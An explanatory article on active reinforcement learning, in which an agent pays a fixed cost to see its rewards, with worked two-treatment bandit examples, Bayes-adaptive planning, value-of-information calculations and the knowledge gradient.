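# Active Reinforcement Learning: Deciding When to Pay to See the Reward

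## An agent that must pay to see its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Usually the agent sees its reward after every action at no cost. In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses at each step what to do and whether to pay a fixed cost to see the reward it has just earned. The reward counts toward its total whether or not it pays. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, sets out the problem in this form. It was written mainly for cases where the reward comes from human evaluators, whose time is expensive.

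*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this problem with an imagined medical trial of two treatments. Both treatments are cheap, but having doctors judge whether they worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. The trial follows a bandit design, in which the results so far influence which treatment the next patient gets. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice among a few fixed options, called "arms", whose average payoffs the chooser does not know at the start.) After 200 patients, the average evaluations of the two treatments differ only slightly, and the researchers must decide whether to continue the trial.

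Standard bandit theory does not account for the £5,000 evaluation fee. It bases the decision to explore only on the estimated difference between the arms, and when that difference is tiny, there is little reason to stop exploring because trying either arm loses almost nothing. A fee can provide that reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that the better treatment is worth £20 more per patient and that 10,000 patients are still to come. Knowing for certain which treatment is better is then worth at most £200,000, the price of forty evaluations. Forty more evaluations are unlikely to settle a question that the first 200 left open, so the hospital would do better to stop paying and use whichever treatment looks slightly ahead. With a million patients to come, the limit rises to £20 million, or 4,000 evaluations, and paying for more may well be worthwhile.

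### The formal problem

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a review of the field, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action (the dynamics), and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

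A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over the horizon, which is the number of steps or episodes that count. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Many treatments also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action there and then follows a given policy, usually the best one.

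The agent does not know the rewards in advance, and often does not know the dynamics either. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over these unknowns, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after each observation. Its current distribution is called its belief, and solving the problem exactly requires planning over beliefs as well as states.

Schulze and Evans write an active reinforcement learning problem as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five entries make up an ordinary MDP: states, actions, dynamics, rewards and horizon. The last, c > 0, is the query cost, a constant in the same units as the reward. The agent knows everything at the outset except P and R. At each time step t it picks a pair (iₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is an ordinary action and iₜ is 1 if the agent queries, that is, pays to see the reward of that action, and 0 if it does not. The environment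 then produces a reward rₜ and a next state. If iₜ = 1, the agent sees rₜ and pays c. If iₜ = 0, it receives the null reward, ⊥, which is simply a blank. Its return is

Return(T) = Σₜ (rₜ − c·iₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = T.

The sum includes every rₜ, even those the agent sees only as ⊥. Suppose three steps have rewards 1, 0 and 1, with a query cost of 0.5. An agent that queries only the first step sees 1, ⊥, ⊥ and gets a return of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that takes the same actions but queries all three steps gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the second reward were −10 instead of 0, both returns would fall by 10, but only the second agent would observe the loss.

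The agent must therefore not treat ⊥ as a reward of zero. Schulze and Evans's agent leaves its belief unchanged when it receives ⊥, since ⊥ gives no information about the reward. A query also has no direct benefit, because paying changes neither the reward nor the next state. The cost c buys only information, which is useful only if it leads the agent to choose differently later. The agent can learn about the dynamics without paying, because it sees the next state either way. Krueger and colleagues point out that in some situations the best agent will learn the dynamics before it knows anything about the rewards, so that it can choose its queries better.

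How the agent should behave depends on how c compares with the returns it can hope for. When c is close to zero, it can run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and query at every step. When c is so large that no information could be worth it, the agent should never query and should act on its prior for the whole horizon. Neither case needs a new theory. For bandits, Krueger and colleagues describe a further regime, in which c far exceeds the differences between the arms. The loss from trying a worse arm is then small compared with the query costs, so the task comes close to "best arm identification", where the aim is to finish with the right arm and the payoffs along the way do not count.

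Acting on the prior alone can work better than it may sound. Krueger and colleagues tested several query rules over 4,096 episodes in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. At a query cost of 10, the agent that never queried did remarkably well, which they attributed to the difficulty of the task and a prior that was rather optimistic about the rewards. This is weak evidence about other tasks, because an agent that never queries can do only as well as its initial beliefs allow. The problem is hardest at moderate query costs, where the agent has to pick out the few rewards worth querying.

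### Two simplifying assumptions

Krueger and colleagues build two simplifications into the problem, and both matter for how far its results carry over to real evaluators.

The first assumption is that a reward arrives without delay once the agent pays for it. This rules out an evaluator who needs time to think or isn't available. Keeping a person on call has its own cost, which the authors suggest could be represented by a query cost that varies with the situation. Changing the query cost doesn't help when the agent acts much faster than the human, because the agent will have taken many more actions before the answer arrives. TAMER, an earlier framework in which a human teacher trains an agent as it acts, accounts for such delays and for noise in the teacher's responses, though the teacher typically rates an action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward. The medical trial fits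 the assumption badly if a doctor can judge a treatment only weeks after giving it, since new patients will need treatment in the meantime.

The second assumption is that the agent can query only the action it is taking now, not one it took earlier or has never taken. To learn the reward of an action, it has to go to the right state, take the action and accept the consequences. If the state is hard to reach, getting there may reduce the agent's total reward more than the query does. Krueger and colleagues defend the restriction for cases where the human sees features of the situation that the agent's description leaves out. For example, a doctor with the patient in the room can judge things that are missing from the patient's record, and would give a poorer answer later from the record alone. They concede that an agent whose description captures everything that matters could just as well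 ask about past or hypothetical actions.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) later took up that possibility. The learner starts with a stored set of experience without any rewards and can choose any states in it for labelling, up to a fixed budget. The paper explicitly contrasts this with active reinforcement learning, where the agent's own exploration limits what it can ask about. Because the experience has already been collected, the learner doesn't have to reach a state to ask about it, and it no longer loses reward by acting badly while it is still learning.

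### Where the problem comes from

For a board game or a simulator, a programmer writes the reward function once, before learning starts. The computer can evaluate it millions of times with little computation, so nobody needs to put a price on seeing the reward. Schulze and Evans observe that the price becomes part of the decision when people construct the rewards piece by piece while the agent is learning, as doctors do in the trial, or as customers do when a company pays them for feedback on a new product.

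Krueger and colleagues want rewards of this kind for tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation. People judge how well these tasks are done by notions such as safety and enjoyment, which may take too much work to write out as a formula. It is easier for a person to watch the agent and score what it does. The person then has to score only the situations that come up, but there may still be a great many of them.

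*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had raised the same concern some months earlier under the heading of scalable oversight. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but no user will do that after every cleaning. The paper proposes studying "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes while its performance still depends on all of them. The paper acknowledges that this discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors.

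"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two versions of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In the first, chance decides which rewards the agent sees. The suggested initial experiment is to show the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and test whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees every reward. In the second, which the paper presents as more interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would help it most. For example, it might learn an Atari game from a handful of questions, such as how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. The second assumption of Krueger and colleagues rules out that question because it is about the past. The agent is also meant to limit its requests and training time, but the proposal doesn't specify how much reward one request is worth. Krueger and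 colleagues specify this by subtracting c from the return for each request, which gives a definite answer, at least in principle, to when the agent should stop asking.

In some semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't choose which rewards to pay to see. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn and colleagues (2016) trained policies that act directly on camera images and improved them with experience for which no reward function was available. The gain came from making better use of this unrewarded experience.

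Evaluation is still expensive, even as systems have improved. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a language model can easily produce billions of tokens, but reliable human feedback on them remains costly. Similarly, drug designers can enumerate billions of candidate molecules, but checking a single one takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. *SynAct* (2026) treats expert attention as the scarce resource in training language-model agents and allocates a fixed budget of it to the decisions that seem to matter most, although its experiments use a stronger language model in place of the expert.

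### Active learning and costly observation of the state

The name comes from active learning, an older idea in supervised machine learning, where the goal is an accurate model. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes active learning as a way to cut the cost of annotation by having people label only the most informative data points. The classic rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the points where the model's predictions are least confident.

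An agent in active reinforcement learning wants a high return, and an accurate model of the rewards is useful only so far as it improves the agent's choices. Learning a reward may not improve them at all. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so a reward attached to that position would be the same for every policy. Krueger and colleagues call such states and actions unavoidable. Paying to see an unavoidable reward is a waste, however uncertain the agent is about it, unless it is also evidence about other rewards that do affect a choice. Uncertainty sampling would still query an unavoidable reward if the agent were uncertain enough about it, because the rule selects queries by uncertainty alone. The method in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule, with the agent asking for feedback after each episode on the state-action pairs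 it is most uncertain about.

A second neighbouring problem is paying to observe the state. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, studied the reverse of the present problem, in which the agent always receives the reward but pays if it measures the next state instead of estimating it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, test their method on a health app that encourages people to be physically active. The app decides when to send a nudge and when to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active, which it cannot otherwise observe. Their model charges no separate fee for a survey, but frequent surveys are a burden and may later leave the user less engaged.

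Gao and colleagues also explain why the two problems call for different behaviour in the long run. An agent that queries its rewards is estimating averages. If the reward function doesn't change over time, as is usually assumed, the estimates improve with each query and the probability that the agent queries again falls to zero. But a hidden state keeps changing. Even an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly cannot work out from last month's survey how committed the user is today, so it may have to keep asking for as long as the app is in use.

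## Two treatments and a paid test: planning over beliefs

An unknown reward function is also a hidden state, but it doesn't change while the agent learns about it. Control theorists were the first to plan around unknown quantities this way. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control", which treats a system's unknown parameters as unobservable parts of its state. Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), developed ways to compute good decisions in a version for MDPs, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Schulze and Evans showed that active reinforcement learning needs only small changes to fit this framework.

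### The belief becomes part of the state

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics or the rewards can still plan, because it knows its own belief and can work out how each possible observation would change that belief. The Bayes-adaptive MDP therefore combines the physical state s and the belief b into one state (s, b). The agent knows how this larger process works, since the belief gives the probability of each observation and Bayes' rule gives the belief that would follow. An exploratory action is then a move from one combined state to another, which the agent can plan like any other move.

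If a treatment either succeeds or fails, the agent can store its belief about the success rate as two numbers. The prior is usually a Beta distribution. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) interprets its two parameters as the numbers of successes and failures "observed" before the trial starts. A uniform prior, which makes every success rate equally plausible, corresponds to one success and one failure. The agent adds one to the matching count after each result it sees, and estimates the success rate as the number of successes divided by the total. Three successes and one failure would turn counts of 1 and 1 into 4 and 2, raising the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent can store beliefs about the dynamics in the same way, by counting how often each next state has followed each action.

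Most work on Bayes-adaptive MDPs assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn the dynamics. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that in many applications the designer can set the reward function from knowledge of the task, while the dynamics are hard to model in advance. Active reinforcement learning also needs a belief about the rewards, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes one in its statement of Duff's formulation. Such a belief is easier to specify for yes-or-no rewards. When rewards can be any real number, the prior on how much they vary needs care, because a uniform prior can lead the agent to conclude that they do not vary at all. The agent would then treat a single query as enough to know an action's reward.

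The agent picks a pair (i, a), where i = 1 means it queries, so a choice among K treatments becomes a choice among 2K actions. It has to decide whether to query before it sees the next state.

The belief update depends on the version chosen. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters of the rewards and dynamics. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent reweights each possible θ as follows:

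without a query: b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ)

with a query: b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ) · P(r | s, a, θ)

The sign ∝ means the agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Both lines use the next state, but only the second uses the reward. The agent can ignore ⊥ only because its own choice produced the blank. If the environment tended to hide bad rewards, a blank would be evidence of a bad reward, and the first line would need another factor.

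The Bellman equation then defines the best achievable value. It expresses the value of a state as the best sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. With k steps left and V₀ = 0,

Vₖ(s, b) = max over (i, a) of { E_b[r(s, a)] − c·i + Σ P(s′, o | s, b, i, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′, b′) }.

Here E_b[r(s, a)] is the reward the agent expects under its current belief, o is either the reward it sees or ⊥, and the sum is over all combinations of next state and o. The expected reward is counted in full whether i is 0 or 1. A policy that takes the maximizing pair (i, a) in every combined state is Bayes-optimal.

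The equation has a separate term for the cost of a query, but the benefit is included in Vₖ₋₁. A query lets the agent choose its later actions based on the reward it sees, instead of using one plan for every possible reward. This flexibility can't lower the expected value of the remaining steps. For a given action, the agent should query exactly when doing so raises that value by more than c. Krueger and colleagues identify this increase with the expected value of sample information, a standard quantity from decision theory. Computing it correctly requires Vₖ₋₁ to include any further queries the agent might make.

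### Why an unseen reward still counts

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes the same problem without putting beliefs into the state. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden and the agent must infer it from observations. Here the full state is (s, θ). The agent sees s but not θ, which stays fixed throughout. After each action, the agent observes the next state, plus the reward if it queried or ⊥ if it did not. Either way, its return changes by r − c·i. Planning in a POMDP means planning over the belief about the hidden part of the state. Since only θ is hidden, planning again uses the combined state (s, b).

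The POMDP explicitly separates collecting a reward from observing it, a distinction that ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore because the agent both adds each reward to its total and learns from it. In active reinforcement learning, an unseen reward must count toward the total without the agent observing it. Otherwise, a query would give the agent no new information, and a sensible agent would have no reason to make one.

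Leaving unseen rewards out of the return would also be a mistake. Suppose a treatment harms patients, with an expected reward of −1, and a query costs 0.5. An agent that counted only the rewards it saw would expect −1.5 from giving the treatment and querying, but 0 from giving it without querying. It would therefore have no reason to prefer a harmless treatment if it never queried. If the treatment instead had an expected reward of 0.8, the agent would expect 0.3 with a query and 0 without one, so it would keep querying even when it had nothing left to learn.

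### A known treatment against an unknown one

According to Jacko, Richard Bellman gave the first Bayesian decision-theoretic treatment of the two-armed problem with yes-or-no results in 1956. Bellman assumed that one arm's success rate was known and proposed working backwards to solve the problem. His decision-maker saw every result for free. The following example keeps his setup and adds a query cost.

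An agent treats patients one at a time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Treatment A succeeds with a known probability of 0.5. Treatment B has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior, so its counts are 1 and 1 and its expected success rate is also 0.5. A query costs c = 0.5. Querying A is pointless because the agent already knows its success rate. Without queries, the two treatments are equally good, and the expected number of successes among n patients is n/2.

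Suppose the agent gives B to the first patient and pays to see the result. This patient does as well on average as with A, so the only loss is the 0.5 for the query. A success changes B's counts to 2 and 1 and raises its expected success rate to 2/3, and the agent gives B to everyone else. A failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent gives everyone else A. The two results are equally likely, so each later patient has an expected success rate of

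½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1/2 = 7/12,

which is 1/12 more than without the query. With m later patients the query gains m/12 and costs 1/2. It breaks even at six later patients and pays when there are more than six.

So far the agent could query only once. To decide whether to query again, it must solve the Bellman equation by backward induction. It first computes the value of every belief it could hold with one patient left, then uses those values to compute the values of beliefs with two patients left, and so on back to the start. With one patient left it never queries, because no later patient could benefit.

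If there are ten patients in total, nine are left after the first query. The agent can then either stop querying or give B to the next patient and pay again.

| First result | B's expected success rate | Value of stopping | Value of querying B again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2/3 | 9 · 2/3 = 6 | 5.5 |
| Failure | 1/3 | 9 · 1/2 = 4.5 | 3.83 |

The 5.5 comes from 2/3 − 1/2 for the patient on whom the agent queries, plus the value of the remaining eight. Another success, with probability 2/3, would raise B's expected rate to 3/4. A failure would lower it to 1/2, the same as A's, so switching would not help. The average over the two outcomes is still 2/3, so the remaining eight patients gain nothing from the query. After a first failure, the second query is even worse, because the patient also receives a treatment that looks inferior.

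These figures assume that the agent stops after the second query, as it should with ten patients. A third query is most promising after one success and one failure, when B's estimated success rate is 1/2 and eight patients remain, but even then querying yields 3.85 and stopping yields 4. The value of the first query is therefore ½ · 6 + ½ · 4.5 = 5.25. The first patient adds nothing to this total because the expected success of 0.5 and the query cost cancel. Never querying yields 5, so the optimal agent queries once and then stays with whichever treatment looks better.

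With fifty patients, the agent again begins with one query on B and, if the result is a failure, gives A to all the others. If the result is a success, the agent now queries B a second time, because this has an expected value of about 32.78 for the remaining 49 patients, against 32.67 for stopping. After a second success, it gives B to everyone left. A failure returns B's estimated success rate to 1/2 with 48 patients left, which is enough to justify a third query, and that result decides between A and B. The second query is worthwhile only because it can lead to the third, so a calculation that looked just one query ahead would value it at zero.

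In the exact solution, the agent's plan depends on the horizon, assuming it doesn't pay when querying and not querying are equally good. With seven patients or fewer, it never queries. With 8 to 43, it queries once. With 44 or more, it queries again if the first result is a success, and with 54 or more, it also queries again after a failure.

*Selecting Computations* (2012) gives a general limit on the number of queries for problems like this one. It considers a program that can run simulated trials, at a cost of c each, before it makes a single choice. One option has a known value λ, and the other has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior. The best program runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials. The proof uses the fact that each new result moves the estimate less than the one before, so eventually no single result can be worth its cost. To apply this to the two treatments, let N be the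 number of patients after the first. Since all of them could benefit from what the agent learns, c/N replaces c. When λ and c are both 0.5, the limit is N/2 − 3 queries. It reaches zero at N = 6, the break-even point found above. At N = 49 it allows 21 queries, but the exact solution never uses more than three, so the limit is a poor guide to when the agent should stop.

Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal on average over the prior. With fifty patients, the optimal agent expects a return of about 28.6, compared with 25 for never querying. An agent that knew B's success rate from the start would expect 31.25. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes, a Bayes-optimal agent can't be expected to do better than one that knows the true process. In a particular case it may do much worse. If B succeeds nine times out of ten, the first result has a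 one-in-ten chance of being a failure. The agent then gives A to the other 49 patients and loses almost twenty successes on average. It accepts this risk because, under a uniform prior, a treatment that fails at the first attempt is more likely to be poor.

### Query first, then stop for good

In each of these solutions, the agent makes all its queries at the start. Krueger and colleagues argue that this holds for bandits generally. If the agent doesn't query at some step, it enters the next step with the same belief and one step fewer in which to use any information, so a query that wasn't worth its cost before can't be worth it now.

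Rearranging a plan also shows that an agent loses nothing by making its queries first. Suppose it intends to treat the first patient without a query and to query on the second and third. It could instead query on the first two patients and treat the third without a query. It would pay the same amount and could expect the same results from its queries, but it would know those results when it chose the unqueried patient's treatment, so that patient would do at least as well as before. Repeating the exchange moves every query to the front of the plan. The number of queries can still depend on their results. With fifty patients, for example, the agent may stop after one, two or three.

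The argument depends on two conditions that always hold in a bandit. The agent must be able to make the same query at any step, and it must learn nothing from steps where it makes no query.

With several states, the first condition fails, because an action whose reward matters may be available only a few steps later. Schulze and Evans ran an approximate planner on a three-state task in which each episode had two unavoidable actions followed by a choice. Over twenty episodes, the agent never queried the unavoidable actions but queried with positive probability at the choice, so querying stopped and restarted in every episode. The Bayes-optimal agent alternates in the same way.

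The second condition fails when the agent doesn't know the dynamics, because it sees the next state even without querying. For example, suppose that in each episode the agent goes through one of two doors into a room, where the only action earns an unknown reward. The agent doesn't know whether the doors lead to the same room. If they do, it gets the same reward whichever door it chooses, so a query would be wasted. With many episodes ahead, it can be best to go through each door once without querying, and to start querying only if the rooms turn out to be different. The agent would then query an action that it had deliberately not queried on an earlier visit. In a bandit, delaying a query this way never helps.

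### The size of the exact problem

The example was easy to solve because only one success rate was unknown. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) shows that such a problem has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible pairs of counts with at most N further results. Fifty results give 1,326 pairs, each corresponding to a belief.

Each additional unknown arm adds two counts. With K yes-or-no arms and a horizon of n, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states at order n²ᴷ, and the solution time grows at the same rate. The number would be larger if the agent didn't query first. While it is querying, it sees one result per step, so it doesn't have to track time separately. For a horizon of 100, two unknown arms give about 4.6 million combinations of counts, three give about 1.7 billion, and ten give roughly 3 × 10²². Krueger and colleagues tested their approximate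 methods on several bandits, including one with six arms and a horizon of 10,000, for which n²ᴷ is 10⁴⁸.

The exact method is more practical for two arms than they suggest when they call it "completely prohibitive in practice". Jacko lists the claim that the Bayes-optimal solution is intractable among the myths about the two-armed problem. With a purpose-built program on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, he could compute and store the best decision for every belief in trials of up to 1,440 patients, or up to 4,440 if he needed only the first decision. The calculation took a few minutes for about 1,000 patients and a few days for about 4,000. His patients' results were free to see, but adding a query cost only changes the comparison made at each belief, without creating new beliefs.

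This matters when judging approximate methods. Schulze and Evans tested their planner on a two-armed bandit with up to forty trials. They said the Bayes-optimal policy would be the ideal comparison but was hard to compute, so they compared against a policy given the better arm in advance, minus the cost of up to three queries. Jacko's program solved trials of sixty patients in a few thousandths of a second, so the ideal comparison was feasible at this size.

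A high query cost can also make the exact problem smaller. An agent that will stop after a few queries doesn't need values for beliefs that it could reach only after many queries. For one known and one unknown option, *Selecting Computations* shows that the time needed to find the optimal policy grows only as 1/c², however many trials the program may run.

The Gittins index is a well-known shortcut for larger ordinary bandits. It assigns each arm a number that depends only on the agent's belief about that arm, and the agent picks the arm with the highest number. Jacko explains that this rule is exactly optimal when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step. Each arm becomes a separate small problem, so the total problem size no longer explodes with K.

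Krueger and colleagues point out that no rule of this kind can be optimal once queries cost something, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third. Suppose that arm X pays the same amount every time, either 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. Arm Y also pays a fixed amount, which is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.4 otherwise. The agent will make one query and then has many steps left. If a third arm is known to pay 0.5, querying X gains an average of 0.05 per later step and querying Y gains only 0.025, so X is the better query. If the third arm pays 0.7, querying X gains nothing, because X pays at most 0.6, while querying Y still gains an average of 0.015 per step. A rule that scores each arm separately would give X and Y the same scores in both cases, so it could not rank X first in one and Y first in the other.

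The exact problem grows even faster with several states. If every state can follow every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable combined states at a horizon of t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. Ten states and ten steps give ten billion, and this count covers only what the agent may learn about the dynamics. Each query multiplies the possibilities by the number of rewards the agent might see. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe the exact problem as intractable in general, so in all but very small MDPs the agent has to approximate, for instance by simulating a sample of possible futures.

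## When a single observation looks worthless

The simplest approximation looks only one query ahead. The agent calculates how much its later choices would improve on average if it saw one more reward and then never queried again, and it queries only if that improvement is worth more than the cost. In the fifty-patient example, the agent would skip the second query, which the optimal agent makes after a first success, but would lose only about 0.06 of a success on average. When the known treatment is more effective, the same rule can keep the agent from ever querying, however many patients remain.

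### Sample information and perfect information

Let μᵢ be the agent's current estimate of the average reward of arm i. If it learns nothing more, it will use the arm with the highest estimate. If it first sees a sample of rewards, its estimates change to μᵢ′, and the best arm may change too. The expected value of sample information, per later step, is

EVSI = E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ,

where E averages over the results the agent might see, weighted by its belief. The expected value of perfect information uses the true averages θᵢ instead:

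EVPI = E[maxᵢ θᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ.

Krueger and colleagues take the first quantity from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. A sample can't be worth more than perfect information, so EVSI never exceeds EVPI.

The one-step value of information is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from observing a single reward. In a bandit, the agent multiplies this value by the number of later steps and compares the result with the sum of the query cost and any reward it expects to lose by taking the action it wants to learn about.

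### A known treatment that succeeds seven times in ten

Suppose treatment A is known to succeed with probability 0.7. Treatment B again has a uniform prior, and a query costs 0.5. One success would raise B's estimated success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, and a failure would lower it to 1/3. The agent would keep using A either way, so the one-step value of a query is zero. An agent that follows the one-step rule uses A for the first patient, learns nothing, and faces the same calculation with one patient fewer, so it never queries.

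Two successes in a row would raise B's estimate to 3/4. The agent could query B once, query it again only if the first result is a success, and switch to B only after two successes.

- The first query costs 0.5, and the patient gives up 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 by receiving B. The total is 0.7.
- The second query happens with probability 1/2. It costs 0.5, and the patient gives up 0.7 − 2/3 = 1/30. This adds ½ · (0.5 + 1/30) = 4/15 to the expected cost.
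- Two successes have probability ½ · 2/3 = 1/3. Each later patient then gains 3/4 − 0.7 = 1/20, so the average gain is 1/60 per later patient.

The expected cost is 0.7 + 4/15 = 29/30, or about 0.97. Dividing it by 1/60 gives 58, so the plan has a net benefit once more than 58 patients follow the two in the plan.

The optimal agent starts querying with even fewer patients because it would make a third query after two successes. A failure on that query would lower B's estimate to 3/5 and send the agent back to A. The third query raises the expected cost to about 1.12, but it raises the gain to 1/40 per later patient, so 45 later patients are enough to justify the plan. Backward induction confirms that the optimal agent begins to query when there are 48 patients in total.

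With a million patients, an agent following the one-step rule would lose more than 44,000 successes on average. Yet if the agent learned without querying that B had succeeded once, the same rule would have it query B whenever more than 16 patients followed. The rule values the first query at zero only because it doesn't account for the possibility of a second query.

Valuing one query as if it revealed B's true success rate leads to the opposite error. That rate exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.3, by an average of 0.15 when it does, so knowing it would be worth 0.3 · 0.15 = 0.045 per later patient. Two queries are worth only 0.017 per later patient, and three are worth 0.025. An agent that made this error would query with only 16 later patients, far too few to justify it. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless use perfect information to estimate the value of knowing single states' rewards in larger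 problems, with a multiplier to adjust how readily the agent queries.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is safer to use as an upper limit. *Selecting Computations* proves that the optimal policy makes at most EVPI/c observations on average, where c is the cost of each one. For n patients, the limit here is 0.045n/0.5 = 0.09n queries. This is below one for 11 patients or fewer, so the agent can rule out querying without solving for the optimal policy. The limit applies only to the average. If B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, A's is 1/2, and the cost per trial is low enough, the optimal policy keeps sampling B as long as successes and failures stay nearly balanced, so it may occasionally spend more than the decision was worth.

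### Why the value can start flat

The table shows what the agent would gain per later patient if it could see a fixed number of B's results before choosing between B and A.

| Results seen | Value per later patient | Average value per result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0267 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0286 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.0364 | 0.0036 |
| 20 | 0.0403 | 0.0020 |

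The value starts at zero because one result is too weak to change the agent's choice here, then jumps and rises slowly towards 0.045. In 1984, the economists Radner and Stiglitz showed more generally that the value of information can have increasing marginal returns over some range. They assumed finitely many possible states and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives sufficient conditions for such increasing returns in a more general framework.

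*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues against reading too much into the flat start, which depends on how one measures a quantity of information. With the measure the paper proposes, returns diminish throughout, and in any non-trivial decision the first small amount of information has positive value. This doesn't help an agent that buys reward observations one at a time, because the problem fixes the unit of information at one observation, and a single observation of treatment B is worth nothing.

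The flat start also affects how an agent should spread its queries. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) finds that with many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely is often better than dividing the measurements equally. Suppose the agent could choose among ten treatments like B, with A still at 0.7. One result from each of two treatments would be worth nothing, since neither could overtake A, but two results from the same treatment would be worth 1/60 per later patient.

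### The knowledge gradient

Operations researchers who use the one-step value to decide what to measure next call it the knowledge gradient. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, Warren Powell's annotated reading list, notes that this rule is optimal when one measurement remains and finds the best alternative in the long run. The long-run guarantee assumes that the learner keeps measuring. An agent that pays for each reward stops when the value looks too low, and in a bandit it never resumes.

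Frazier and Powell's remedy, KG(*), calculates the average value per measurement for batches of different sizes and uses the highest. For treatment B, batches of two and three tie for the highest average, at 1/120 per later patient. If each query costs the agent 0.7, including forgone reward, querying is worthwhile when more than 84 patients follow. The optimal agent needs only 45 because it can stop after a failure, whereas the batch calculation assumes it will make every query in the batch. KG(*) therefore makes the agent too cautious in this example, but the agent does query when the horizon is long enough.

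The calculation is easiest when beliefs and rewards follow normal distributions. Let Δ be the gap between B's estimate and A's known average, σ² the variance of the agent's belief about B's average, and σ_W² the variance of one reward around that average. After k observations, B's estimate will have moved by a random amount with standard deviation

sₖ = σ² / √(σ² + σ_W²/k).

The value of the k observations per later step is

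sₖ · f(−Δ/sₖ), where f(z) = z·Φ(z) + φ(z),

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. This is never exactly zero, because a normal observation could always be extreme enough to change the choice. It can still be negligible. When Δ is five times sₖ, the value is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of sₖ.

Krueger and colleagues use this kind of approximation for yes-or-no rewards because they know of no efficient way to compute the multi-step knowledge gradient for them exactly. The approximation can hide the problem it is meant to solve, by giving a positive value to a single result that can't change the decision. For treatment B, Δ is 0.2, σ² is 1/12 and the average variance of one result is 1/6. The normal formula gives a value per later patient of 0.009 for one result and 0.018 for two, while the correct values are 0 and 0.017.

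### Why separate scores fail

The knowledge gradient compares each arm with the best of the others, which an index cannot do. The earlier example of arms X and Y allowed only one query. *Selecting Computations*, which Krueger and colleagues cite to rule out index rules, gives an example where the agent can observe both uncertain arms, one after the other.

Arm 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and arm 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in both cases. A third arm has a known value λ. Before making its one final choice, the agent can pay 0.2 to learn the exact value of arm 1, arm 2 or both. Working backwards gives these expected returns.

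| Known value λ | Choose now | Observe arm 1 first | Observe arm 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.013 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.113 | 1.175 |

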